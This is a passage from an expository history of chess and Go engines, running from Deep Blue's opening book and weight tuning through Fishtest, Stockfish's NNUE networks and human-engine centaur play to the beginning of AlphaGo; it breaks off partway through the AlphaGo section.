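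Deep Blue added a move's bonus to its search score. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, d4 has a bonus of 10 points, so another move has to score more than 10 points higher in the search to be chosen instead. If d4 scored 15 in the search and e4 scored 22, Deep Blue would play d4, because its total would be 25. If e4 scored 30, Deep Blue would play e4 and depart from the grandmasters' preference. It could therefore still find a better move that established theory had overlooked. When the bonus for a move was unusually large, however, Deep Blue could play it without searching and save time for later.

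In game 2 of the rematch, the first nine moves came from the handmade book and the next eight directly from the extended book. Bonuses of 17 and 9 points supported the next two moves, including the advance of the a-pawn. Kasparov's reply to that advance was not in the database, and Deep Blue played the rest of the game without the books. The extended book had already worked well alone in 1996, when a configuration error left Deep Blue without its handmade book for the whole second game of the match. Deep Blue still followed established theory until Kasparov played a new move on move 13, and it reached a respectable position, though it lost.

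The grandmasters had also prepared lines specifically for Kasparov, but none of them came up in the rematch because he avoided his usual openings to get Deep Blue into unfamiliar positions early. This also led him into positions he knew less well. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat counted his choice of openings among the reasons for his defeat.

Deep Blue's more general opening book may have decided the last game. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played, and made a known mistake on his seventh move. Deep Blue sacrificed a knight for a pawn on e6, exposing Kasparov's king, and he resigned after 19 moves. He later said he had believed the machine would never make that sacrifice. Illescas said in an interview that the team had studied the position on the morning of the game, which fed Kasparov's suspicions. But Hsu and Benjamin said the sacrifice had been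 in the book for weeks, and Illescas later deferred to Benjamin, as Doggers reports in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*.

If the sacrifice came from the opening book, stored human knowledge gave Deep Blue a winning position without deep calculation. It is less clear that this shows the value of having grandmasters on the team. Opening experts already knew that Kasparov's move was a mistake, so a collection of published games might have supplied the same reply.

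### Software that checked the hand-set weights

In 1988, the team tuned its previous machine, Deep Thought, by adjusting about 100 weights to better match grandmasters' moves in 868 games. The Chinook team later tried this approach and was disappointed. Deep Thought's developers soon noticed, as Tesauro later did in backgammon, that closer agreement with experts did not necessarily mean better play. As they refined the method, the program played slightly better but also more erratically. For Deep Blue, the team used automated tools mainly to find weights that a person should recheck.

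One tool changed the weights of a few features at a time and kept the changes that helped, until the weights settled, though some never did. The team called the features with unsettled weights "noisy", because their exact weights seemed to make little difference, and considered them candidates for revision by hand.

Tesauro supplied the other tool, which used comparison training, his method of ranking an expert's move above the alternatives. The team applied it to the weights for pawn shelter, the protection a king gets from the pawns in front of it, and found that the hand-set weights were systematically too low. People then raised them by hand before the rematch, and Campbell and colleagues cited some evidence that this improved the machine's play.

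Benjamin could trace the mistake with the rooks to a particular exchange and explain why it came too early. But a person who plays practice games can easily miss a group of weights that are all somewhat too low, because they may not produce any single move that looks wrong. The tool found this pattern by comparing many positions. The correction still came from human chess, since the tool learned from experts' moves, and people had chosen which features it should examine. Campbell said 20 years later that the machine learning methods of the time had been too primitive to help much in building Deep Blue.

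### What the grandmasters' work was worth

The team's priorities are good evidence that the people who knew Deep Blue best thought it needed more chess knowledge, though they had no way to measure whether they were right. After the 1996 match, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time before the rematch designing, testing and tuning the evaluation function. Hsu estimated that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team knowingly gave up this speed to work on chess knowledge.

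The closest thing to a measurement came from a hardware bug in early 1997, which slowed a single chess chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. The team played it against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu calculated with about 95 percent confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger. This is roughly consistent with the Elo formula, which gives a player rated exactly 200 points higher an expected score of 0.76 per game, and so at most about a 6 percent chance of winning ten games in a row.

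Greater speed cannot explain that result. Hsu noticed that the commercial programs had serious positional weaknesses, which the chip repeatedly exploited. But the programs also searched differently from Deep Blue, for instance in which forcing moves they followed beyond the normal depth. The test also compared Deep Blue with other people's programs, not with Deep Blue before Benjamin's work. The team published no ablation matching the 1997 machine against a copy with the 1996 features and weights, running at the same speed.

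Other games show that the grandmasters could still find weaknesses in a machine that usually beat them. Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the system, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu therefore estimated its rating at over 2700, among the top ten players in the world. That estimate may be somewhat high if Hoane was right about grandmasters who play without prize money. Even so, Benjamin and his colleagues were probably well over 100 points weaker than the machine. They could still help because the machine, though it rarely miscalculated, could misjudge a quiet position that any of them would have understood.

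The rematch was too short to measure Deep Blue's strength precisely. Kasparov's rating was about 2815, and Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 against him corresponds to a performance rating of about 2875. Hsu did not take this figure very seriously because there were so few games. The standard error of the average score is about 0.15 points per game, nearly twice the 0.08 by which Deep Blue exceeded an even score.

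Friedel believed that the individual moves were clearer evidence. He and Kasparov checked Deep Blue's moves with Fritz, which he described as 1,000 times less powerful. Fritz found 80 percent of them within a minute or so and most of the rest after six to eight hours, but it never found a handful, perhaps 1 percent. Friedel concluded that Deep Blue's programming had made the difference, not its speed, but this does not quite follow. With a thousandth of the power, Fritz would have needed about 50 hours to match three minutes of Deep Blue's calculation, so six to eight hours were too few to rule out speed as the reason it missed those moves.

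The match's most famous move shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. On move 37 of game 2, Deep Blue could have gone after material with its queen, but it moved a bishop to e4 instead, which left Kasparov without counterplay. The move seemed so human to him that he suggested a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat gave a more ordinary account. The machine had spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three, and its search had found that Kasparov would get good compensation for the material. The move therefore needed both a search that reached the critical positions and an evaluation function that counted the compensation in Kasparov's favor.

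Schaeffer and Plaat, who had watched the match in New York, thought the tuning by Benjamin and others had been important and the biggest progress since 1996 was in the evaluation function. They also thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take his chances. Campbell had expected a draw, even before the final game. Kasparov's view has changed the most. In 1997 he called the machine's play a mystery and demanded an explanation. Decades later, with modern engines to check the games, he told Doggers that both he and Deep Blue had played very poorly, and that by the last game he was already psychologically crushed.

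Some of that pressure had nothing to do with chess knowledge or speed. At a reunion of the participants (ChessBase, *25 years later*, 2022), Benjamin said that the move that really frightened Kasparov was the result of a bug and came in the first game, which Kasparov won.

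## Chess engines from Rybka to Stockfish, 2005 to 2026

Deep Blue's team set most of the program's weights by hand and never played enough games to check them. About ten years later, an engine on a good personal computer could play a game against itself in one second, and the people who tuned engines began to settle their arguments with such games. Strong players still suggested what chess knowledge an engine should include, but statistics and then neural networks replaced their judgment about how much each piece of knowledge should count.

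Engines became far stronger during these years. *PAWN* (2026) gives an estimated rating of 2747 for the first version of Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, and 3692 for Stockfish 18. By the Elo formula, the first version would score, on average, less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18.

### Larry Kaufman's measurements

In a 1999 article for the magazine *Chess Life*, the American player Larry Kaufman used recorded games to work out what the pieces are worth. He started with about 925,000 games and kept nearly 300,000 in which both players had ratings of at least 2300. He then picked out games in which a particular imbalance, such as a rook against a knight, lasted at least three full moves, and compared the players' results with what their ratings predicted. The side with the rook did better against a knight and one pawn, and slightly worse against a knight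 and two pawns. Kaufman put the difference between a rook and a knight at 1¾ pawns.

Experts had valued the exchange (a rook for a bishop or knight) at anywhere from one pawn, the view of former world champion Tigran Petrosian, to two. Kaufman's data suggested a reason for the disagreement. The exchange was worth only 1.15 pawns if the player who gave up the rook had the bishop pair, and Petrosian may have had such positions in mind.

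The bishop pair was worth half a pawn on average, though less while most pawns were still on the board. This surprised Kaufman, because grandmasters often gave up the pair in the opening for advantages he thought were worth less.

These values describe games between people, including their mistakes. Kaufman wrote in a 2012 book that the best values for people differ somewhat from those for computers. To find an engine's values, somebody had to measure them in its own games.

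Kaufman did this for Rybka, an engine by the programmer Vasik Rajlich. A user called ludicrous posted the readme for its first test version as *Rybka Read Me File* (2005). The readme promised a fully knowledgeable evaluation function and defined knowledge strictly: "chess knowledge wins chess games. If it doesn't, it isn't knowledge."

Kaufman described his job to Shahade (2008) in *Interview With an American Medallist*. He received a file with the terms of the evaluation function, assigned a number to each, and added terms he thought were missing. He tested every proposed change by playing Rybka with the change against Rybka without it. A typical test consisted of 100,000 games of about one second each and took just over a day.

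He needed so many games because most principles of chess strategy matter only once in every few hundred games. If a new rule turns a draw into a win in one game out of 300, the average score rises by 0.5/300, or about 0.0017 points per game, which is little more than one rating point.

Some of the results contradicted chess books and Kaufman's own expectations. He had added a term for "pawn islands", groups of pawns that cannot support one another, but the tests gave it a tiny weight. Knights on very good squares were worth much more than he would have guessed. *The New Chess World Champion* credits his tuning method with helping to make Rybka 3, the strongest engine in the world in 2008, much stronger than Rybka 2.3.1. Kaufman became a grandmaster only late that year, by winning the World Senior Championship, so he had done this work with a lower title than Benjamin's.

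In 2007 Kaufman also started another engine, later called Komodo, with the programmer Don Dailey. He recalls in *About Komodo* that it passed Rybka 3 within about two years of his leaving the Rybka team. In *GM Kaufman speaks about his pet dragon* (Nastasio, 2019), he said that all of Komodo's evaluation features were defined according to his ideas. The weights were also his at first, but testing and automated methods gradually changed them.

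### Fishtest

One person with one computer can test only a few ideas a week this way. In early 2013, the programmer Gary Linscott started Fishtest, a website that distributes Stockfish's test games among volunteers' computers. By June 2018 it had 1,130 testers and 162 developers, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish. The guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, requires a compiler, some standard programming tools and a GitHub account, but not a chess rating. A normal change has to pass two tests against the current version. In the short test, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. The long test allows six times as much.

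Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential test, which updates the evidence as results come in and stops once they clearly favour either accepting or rejecting the change. In November 2025, for example, contributors proposed new inputs for the neural network that Stockfish uses by now. sscg13 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, gives the results. The change passed the short test after 63,424 games and the long one after 27,876. Fishtest counts games in pairs, in which the two versions play the same opening once with each colour. These are the pairs from the long test:

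| New version's results | Points out of 2 | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | 0 | 23 |
| A loss and a draw | 0.5 | 3,033 |
| Two draws, or a win and a loss | 1 | 7,530 |
| A win and a draw | 1.5 | 3,318 |
| Two wins | 2 | 34 |

The new version's average score, s, was 0.50551 per game, a lead of just under 4 rating points. The test compares two hypotheses about its true expected score. If the change is too small to be worth having, the expected score is s₀, and if it is a real improvement, the expected score is s₁. Fishtest sets these limits at 0.5 and 2.5 points on a version of the Elo scale that allows for how much the results vary. In this test, they work out at about 0.50035 and 0.50175. The evidence for the improvement is approximately

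L = n (s₁ − s₀) (s − (s₀ + s₁)/2) / σ²

where n is the number of pairs and σ² is the variance of the average score in a pair, here 0.0295. The midpoint between the two hypotheses is 0.50105, and the actual score was 0.00446 above it. So

L = 13,938 × 0.0014 × 0.00446 / 0.0295 ≈ 2.95

The test stops when L reaches 2.94 or −2.94, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision at about 5 percent. A value of 2.94 means the results are about 19 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. If the average score had stayed near the midpoint, L would have stayed near zero and the games would have continued.

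A change that makes no difference has about a 5 percent chance of passing the short test and a smaller chance of passing the long one, so fewer than one in 400 such changes should pass both.

The calculation uses only the results of games, so it works equally well whether an idea comes from a grandmaster or from a programmer who hardly plays chess. An expert's opinion would add little, because nobody could see such a small gain by watching the games. A grandmaster might also be right that a feature matters in chess but wrong that a rule for it would help Stockfish, for example because another part of the program already covers it.

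Kaufman, a strong player, was now contributing to engine development by arguing about the statistics of testing. In a forum thread with Linscott, *sprt and margin of error*, he described trying Fishtest's method on two versions of Komodo, one searching a single move deeper than the other. The test stopped only when the stronger version had 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, long after an ordinary calculation would have left no doubt about which was stronger. Linscott replied that the settings suited small improvements.

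Fishtest can also set weights without a person suggesting the values. It plays two versions of the engine against each other, with each chosen weight slightly higher in one version than in the other, and then moves all of these weights a little towards the winner's values. For instance, a weight of 30 might be set to 34 in one version and 26 in the other. If the version with 34 wins both of two games, the weight might rise to 30.4. Two games are very weak evidence, but over many thousands of games the random steps tend to cancel out and the useful ones add up. The procedure has trouble with a weight that rarely affects the score, for the same reason that Kaufman needed 100,000 games.

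### What very fast games can miss

Some people who knew chess well thought that Fishtest rejected good ideas. In the 2015 forum thread *Couple more ideas*, Tsvetkov argued that half of the reasonable evaluation terms that failed in Stockfish were not bad, but that the engine could not use them. Another forum member had tried one of Tsvetkov's ideas, a bonus for positions in which White's advanced pawns hem in Black's castled king. In one test game, with nine seconds for the whole game, the new version reached an almost ideal position of this kind. It did not find the winning plan, and the game ended in a draw.

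Louis Zulli replied that Fishtest had been a great asset but had produced an engine optimized to play against itself at extremely short time limits. He wondered how many rejected ideas would have helped in games of normal length, or made the engine more useful for analysis.

Later results support part of this objection. The new inputs of November 2025 gained about 2 rating points in the short test, nearly 4 in the long one and about 7 in a third test with more computing time. These estimates are somewhat too high, because a sequential test stops when the results look good, but the trend is clear enough. Ten days later, a set of adjustments by Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656*, failed the short test after 108,320 games, then passed the long one after 43,272, and Stockfish's developers accepted it. They can correct for the bias towards fast games by running longer ones, but only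 if somebody suspects that a failed idea deserves a second test.

### A network from shogi

Until 2020, people still wrote the terms of Stockfish's evaluation function, but Fishtest's test results determined which terms stayed and how much each counted. AlphaZero had already shown that neural networks could evaluate positions better, but they were too slow for an engine that examines tens of millions of positions per second.

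The solution came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Yu Nasu, a computer shogi enthusiast, proposed a network in 2018 that an ordinary processor could run fast enough for this kind of search. He called it the "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE.

Each input to the original network describes where a piece stands in relation to a king, for example a white knight on f3 with the white king on g1. Each active input has a list of numbers, and the first layer adds these lists together. With 30 pieces besides the kings, a full calculation adds 30 lists. But if the knight moves from f3 to e5 without capturing anything, the engine can subtract the list for f3, add the list for e5, and keep the rest of the sum. It has to repeat the full calculation only when a king moves. The remaining layers are small, so they take little time.

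Stockfish's developers added the network to its code on 6 August 2020. It was still about half as fast as the hand-written evaluation, according to *Chess AI* (2021), but much more accurate. In a 60,000-game test against the version without the network, Stockfish with the network won 24,193 games and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 rating points. All the changes in the previous release, Stockfish 11, had together added 50 points.

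The network was trained by supervised learning on scores from Stockfish itself, not on experts' moves or the results of games. The engine produced these scores by searching ahead from millions of positions with its hand-written evaluation. The network then learned to predict each score from the position alone. When Stockfish used the network at the end of a new search, it was as if the engine had looked further ahead.

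This first network therefore inherited much human chess knowledge, because people had written the rules that produced its labels, and Fishtest had tuned them. Similarly, the network in Kaufman's Komodo Dragon 2 learned from a great many very fast games played by Komodo 14, the last version with his hand-made evaluation (ChessBase, 2021).

In June 2021, Stockfish's developers changed the source of their training labels. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish's newest network had trained on data from Leela, an open project whose network learns from self-play, as AlphaZero did. By the release of Stockfish 18 in January 2026, the training data contained over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, released that September, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all of which a strong Leela network had rescored.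 Each release gained around 45 rating points over the previous one.

So the labels no longer came from rules that people had written. People still had to decide which positions to include and how to combine several stages of training, with little theory to guide them. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) found only vague advice on how to build a good training set, with no explanation of why it worked. The developers could use Fishtest to find out which of two finished networks was stronger, but not which data to try next.

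### Removing the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish kept its old evaluation function for almost three years after adding the network. Its developers stopped improving the function but thought it might still provide ideas for the network or the search, which it did not. By 2023, the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough score was enough.

The old function made up roughly 25 percent of Stockfish's code, according to the message that accompanied the change, Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without it lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 rating points, with margins of error of about one point. Nearly everything that experts and programmers had written into Stockfish about evaluating a position now added about 2 points to the network's strength. On its own, the old function was about 250 points weaker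 than the network, according to project documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

The project's own announcement confirms that Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the classical evaluation function. The Chess Programming Wiki names Stockfish 16 instead, but it dates that release to 30 June 2023. *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023) dates the function's removal from the development version to 11 July, so Stockfish 16 must still have contained it. Buchwald (2023, *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*) cleaned up the leftover code two days after the removal.

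A user rightly objected in *About removal of classical evaluation* that the change would have failed the project's normal test for simplifications. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, that test is supposed to reject a loss of 1.75 points on Fishtest's adjusted Elo scale. The three losses were between 3.7 and 4.6 points on the same scale. The developers knew about the loss in strength and accepted it because they no longer wanted to maintain the code and hoped to find a faster replacement. Version 16.1 included a second, smaller network for lopsided positions, but the developers dropped it in Stockfish 19 because it had played some of those positions badly.

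Other users minded losing the explanation more than losing 2 points. The developer of the Stockfish derivative ShashChess, who posts as amchess, complained in Soszynski's thread that the network was a black box. Players could match the terms of the old evaluation to ideas in strategy books, and programmers could switch them off one by one to imitate a weaker human opponent. Players could also compare the old evaluation with the network to get some idea of where the engine's judgment went beyond anything a person could use.

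syzygy (2023), in the same thread, replied that older versions of Stockfish were still available and that anyone could keep the function in a version of their own, as amchess planned to do. The aim of the project was to make Stockfish stronger. In a later exchange with amchess, syzygy called the removal a judgment call by the maintainers and added that it was hard to justify spending Fishtest's resources on code that did not make the engine stronger.

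That resolves the practical complaint, but the more serious loss had already happened in 2020, when the network took over most of the scoring. After that, the readable function could show how an older Stockfish would have scored a position, but usually not why the current one had chosen its move. Kaufman told Nastasio in 2019 that engines with neural networks "know" things too complex to teach to a standard engine, and that "we don't even know what they are".

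### What people still supply

People still design the network's inputs. The change that passed Fishtest in November 2025 added "threat inputs", each of which describes one piece attacking another, such as a white knight on f3 attacking a black pawn on e5. Earlier networks received the positions of the knight and the pawn separately and had to learn that one attacked the other. Any beginner knows what a threat is, but no expert had to say how serious each threat was, because training set the weights.

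Finding a version that was fast enough took more than half a year and a discussion of over 11,000 messages. The developers of other engines, including Monty and PlentyChess, had worked on the same idea. *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026) records that PlentyChess also used inputs for pairs of pawns. Stockfish 19 has such inputs too. TD-Gammon had combined human-designed inputs with learned weights in much the same way.

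Such ideas need not come from people. Triller (2025) reported in the forum thread *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* that a Stockfish change, apparently made with the help of a language model, had passed the long test. Fishtest tests these proposals like any others.

People also choose the openings for the test games. If two nearly identical engines always began from the normal starting position, they would play similar games and draw most of them, so testers would learn little about whether a change helped. Since Stockfish 16.1, the openings have come from the public game database of Lichess, a free chess site. The new collection is ten times larger than the previous one.

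Many of these openings clearly favour one side. Judging from the totals of wins, losses and draws in the long test of the threat inputs, the two versions won one game each in 4,031 of the 13,938 pairs, presumably because whoever had the better side of the opening won. Each version plays every opening with both colours, so the imbalance favours neither, but this cannot make up for kinds of position that the collection leaves out.

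Finally, people notice positions that an engine misjudges, and decide whether a mistake matters even if it loses few games. Stockfish sometimes lost track of a forced checkmate it had already found. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) describes a correction that raised the number of mates it found in a set of 6,554 positions from 3,337 to 3,437. The change passed the short test but failed the long one after 75,360 games, and the developers still accepted it.

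## Human and engine teams in freestyle and correspondence chess

Grandmasters could still improve Deep Blue after it became stronger than them, because they had months to study its mistakes. Overruling an engine during a game is harder, since the person has to recognize a mistake before it is played. Freestyle and correspondence chess tested whether people could do this. In freestyle chess, entrants may play with any mix of people and engines, and players call a team of both a "centaur". In correspondence chess, players can spend days on a move and may consult engines.

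When a centaur, a team of a human and an engine, beats a grandmaster, the win is little evidence that the human helped, because the engine could have won alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, therefore reserves the word "synergy" for teams that do better than their stronger member. If a team does worse, because the engine would have played better without the person, the synergy is negative.

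### The amateurs who won in 2005

Garry Kasparov proposed that grandmasters play each other using chess engines, and tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov. The match ended 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Since both players had an engine, the match could not show whether a grandmaster with an engine was better than an engine alone.

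The first PAL/CSS freestyle tournament, held online in 2005, also admitted engines playing without human help. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, about 50 teams from 20 countries entered the qualifier, and grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined for the main stage. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1381, who used three ordinary computers.

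Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually started with two or three candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or the engines' consensus. Each explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones in Shredder and Fritz, two engines whose tendencies they knew well. In the final, against a team led by grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, almost every engine favored a pawn push on move 23. Cramton and Stephen, who won the game, moved their queen instead, because Black would then have to misplace his own queen before advancing his central pawns.

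Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their engines less well. He later told Communications of the ACM that he was sure this held in all fields where people work with machines.

One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule. Cramton and Stephen won the final with one win and three draws, and the win owed a lot to the opening. Stephen had tried the line in hundreds of games on the chess server. On move 16 the pair played a pawn advance he had found in a correspondence game, and he thought Black might already be lost by move 18, well before they overruled the engines. Their ratings measured how well they played without help and didn't capture this knowledge of the opening, so some of what Kasparov called process was specialist knowledge.

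### When unaided engines caught up

An unaided engine chose every move, but a person still picked the hardware and usually prepared an opening book. In 2007, a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, finished first among 112 participants in a qualifier (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007), but came sixth in the ten-player final. Rybka's programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won the tournament (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

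Kenneth Regan, a computer chess expert, compared moves instead of results in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4 to examine 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008, and 849 by engines in the same years. Freestyle entrants took 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but they did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the average size of their mistakes.

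It is hard to tell from this how much the people contributed. A performance needed only 100 moves, or a few games, to count, so luck helps decide who tops such a list. Agreement with Stockfish is also an imperfect measure of strength, as agreement with experts was in backgammon. The engines that made the smallest mistakes had often played in slower test matches, with two hours for the first 40 moves.

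By 2013, some members of a forum for Rybka users thought that people no longer added anything to an engine's play in 90-minute games, though they still did with a day per move. The economist Tyler Cowen discussed their views in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for* (2013). He expected that people who correct programs that read medical scans would eventually add nothing either. Cowen thought a person's most lasting contribution would be to notice where engines disagreed and make them look deeper. But the closer engines came to perfect play, the harder it would be to know which one to trust.

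The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allowed 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Its 30 entrants all played one another and could decide before each round whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the results after 18 of the 29 rounds, when centaurs had played 96 games against unaided engines and led 53.5 points to 42.5.

| Centaurs' colour | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Share of points |
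|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs played White more often, which is an advantage. Weighting both colours equally reduces their score from 55.7 to 54.4 percent, which is equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the lead could be due to chance.

The centaurs' lead could also be due to equipment. In 30 of the games, they faced a private engine running on powerful computers, and each side won four. Their whole lead came from the other 66 games, against Stockfish and two other widely used engines. Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. The winning entrant, Intagrand, scored 20.5 points out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*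 (Ang, 2014) describes Intagrand as a team of four that included a leading compiler of opening books. Alcala, who worked alone, finished one point behind.

In 2017 an unaided engine called Zor won a large freestyle tournament, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. Juan Molina, who played in the tournament, posted statistics on it under the name Ozymandias in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds Zor had three wins and 17 draws, and the leading centaur had two wins and 18 draws. Two of Zor's opponents had performed more than 200 rating points worse than Zor, and one of them repeated a losing line up to move 26. Centaurs together scored 49 percent of their possible points, calculated from Molina's figures.

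By 2017, engines playing alone were about as strong as teams of humans and engines, known as centaurs, but not clearly better. The essayist Gwern estimated that the centaur era lasted barely a decade. The tournament results are consistent with that estimate, but they include too few games to date the change precisely.

People still contributed something. Molina thought the operator of one losing engine had been too busy running the event to correct its opening book. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* argues that where people add value can change as engines improve, and in freestyle it seems to have shifted from choosing moves to preparing the engine before the game.

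### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have enough time to question an engine's choice, but they now find it very hard to win. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) observes that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

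A poster in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* noticed that only the last-placed player in that final had won or lost more than two games. The poster checked a couple of that player's losses with Stockfish and found the final positions were even, so the player probably lost those games for reasons other than the chess.

Before engines adopted neural networks, Edwards could still win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, a well-known book and the engines of the time recommended castling on move 21, which would have left White a pawn ahead. But each side would have had a queen and one bishop, with the bishops on squares of different colours. Black could then have blocked White's pawns on the dark squares to set up a fortress, a position that the stronger side cannot break into. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless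 and moved a rook instead. He won the resulting ending, which had rooks as well as bishops. The engines could not look far enough ahead to distinguish the two endings.

In the world championship final, Edwards chose an opening that his opponent, Sergey Osipov, had previously handled inaccurately. It led to a fixed pawn structure that gave Edwards time for long manoeuvres. He planned to force a black pawn step by step to b3, then attack on the other side of the board. Getting the pawn to b5 took dozens of moves. Edwards believed he could force it further, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. Edwards thinks such long plans may be the main hope left for people. His examples show that he assessed some positions better than the engines did, but the only example from the final was this drawn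 game.

Opening research is less useful in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before each game. Seven correspondence players played a Chess960 cup final from August 2022 to June 2026. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), the organizers needed another tie-break after the standard ones, which began with the number of wins.

### Mistakes, missing knowledge and draws

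Centaurs may have lost their advantage because their human members made mistakes, because they had nothing useful to add, or because the games were heading for a draw whatever they did.

Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, listed 15 of the Freestyle Battle's 435 scheduled games in which a blunder or malfunction distorted the result or might have done so. Seven involved mouse slips or wrongly entered moves, and in two a player resigned without good reason. At least two others were due to engine bugs. Better software could prevent most mouse slips and entry errors, and these errors do not show whether a person's chess judgment is useful. They also cannot explain the 2017 results, because the centaurs still scored only about half the points after Molina had corrected for obvious blunders.

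In 2014, Erdogan Günes chose wrongly between two moves that several engines rated about equal. His move led to a drawn ending, while the other would have won through a rook sacrifice whose benefit came about ten moves later. His opponent's engine, Komodo, found the win while Günes was thinking. In later tests on one computer, Stockfish found the winning move in three minutes, while Houdini, another popular engine, took 80 minutes to rate it even slightly higher. Choosing between engines could still decide a game, but Günes had no easy way to know which one to trust.

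Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied this difficulty with simulated teams. One partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and the other was a version of Leela. When they disagreed, a third program, the "manager", chose which partner's move to play. In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong, and each team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish.

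| Who chose the moves | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Team managed by a much stronger engine | Up to 50% |
| Team managed by a program trained to pick the better partner | 54% |

The trained manager saw only the position, not the moves the partners suggested, and had learned from game results which partner to trust. Knowing the partners mattered more than chess skill, which supports Kasparov's claim about process.

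But the advantage shrank when Shoresh and Loewenstein used stronger versions of Leela, and in the two most unequal teams neither manager improved on Leela alone. A manager that could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue, however, still gained a good deal from Maia's moves. No real player has that information, so centaurs could not expect to do as well. The experiment shows that a weaker partner can still make useful suggestions even when no one can tell which ones they are. A real centaur might do better than these teams, because a person can question the engine before deciding.

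Draws limit what even a perfect manager could gain. If a fraction D of games is drawn, a player who wins all the others averages 1 − D/2 points per game. With 60 percent draws, roughly the rate between centaurs and engines in 2014, the average is 0.70, equivalent to a lead of about 147 rating points. With 90 percent draws, it is 0.55, or about 35 rating points. A small advantage is also very hard to detect in a slow form of chess. If 90 percent of games are drawn, a lead of 10 rating points takes about 480 games to reach two standard errors.

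In correspondence chess, draws are probably the main reason people can no longer show an advantage. Draws cannot be the reason in very fast games, where engines make more mistakes. Cowen noted that people had for some time been unable to help in games of 30 or 60 seconds, presumably because they had no time to find those mistakes. Like Fishtest, the Top Chess Engine Championship uses unbalanced openings, which The Spectator credits with preventing too many draws. Games between centaurs and engines from such openings, with plenty of time to think, would better test what people can still add.

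## Go from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, with and without human games

Computers could not beat the best Go players until almost twenty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written a good evaluation function for the game. In 2016, DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, beat one of the world's best players with AlphaGo, which had learned to propose moves by studying human games. The following year, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became much stronger than AlphaGo without using any human games.

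### What AlphaGo took from people

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the policy network first learned to imitate people. It trained on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on KGS, an internet Go server. The most accurate version predicted the player's move 57 percent of the time.

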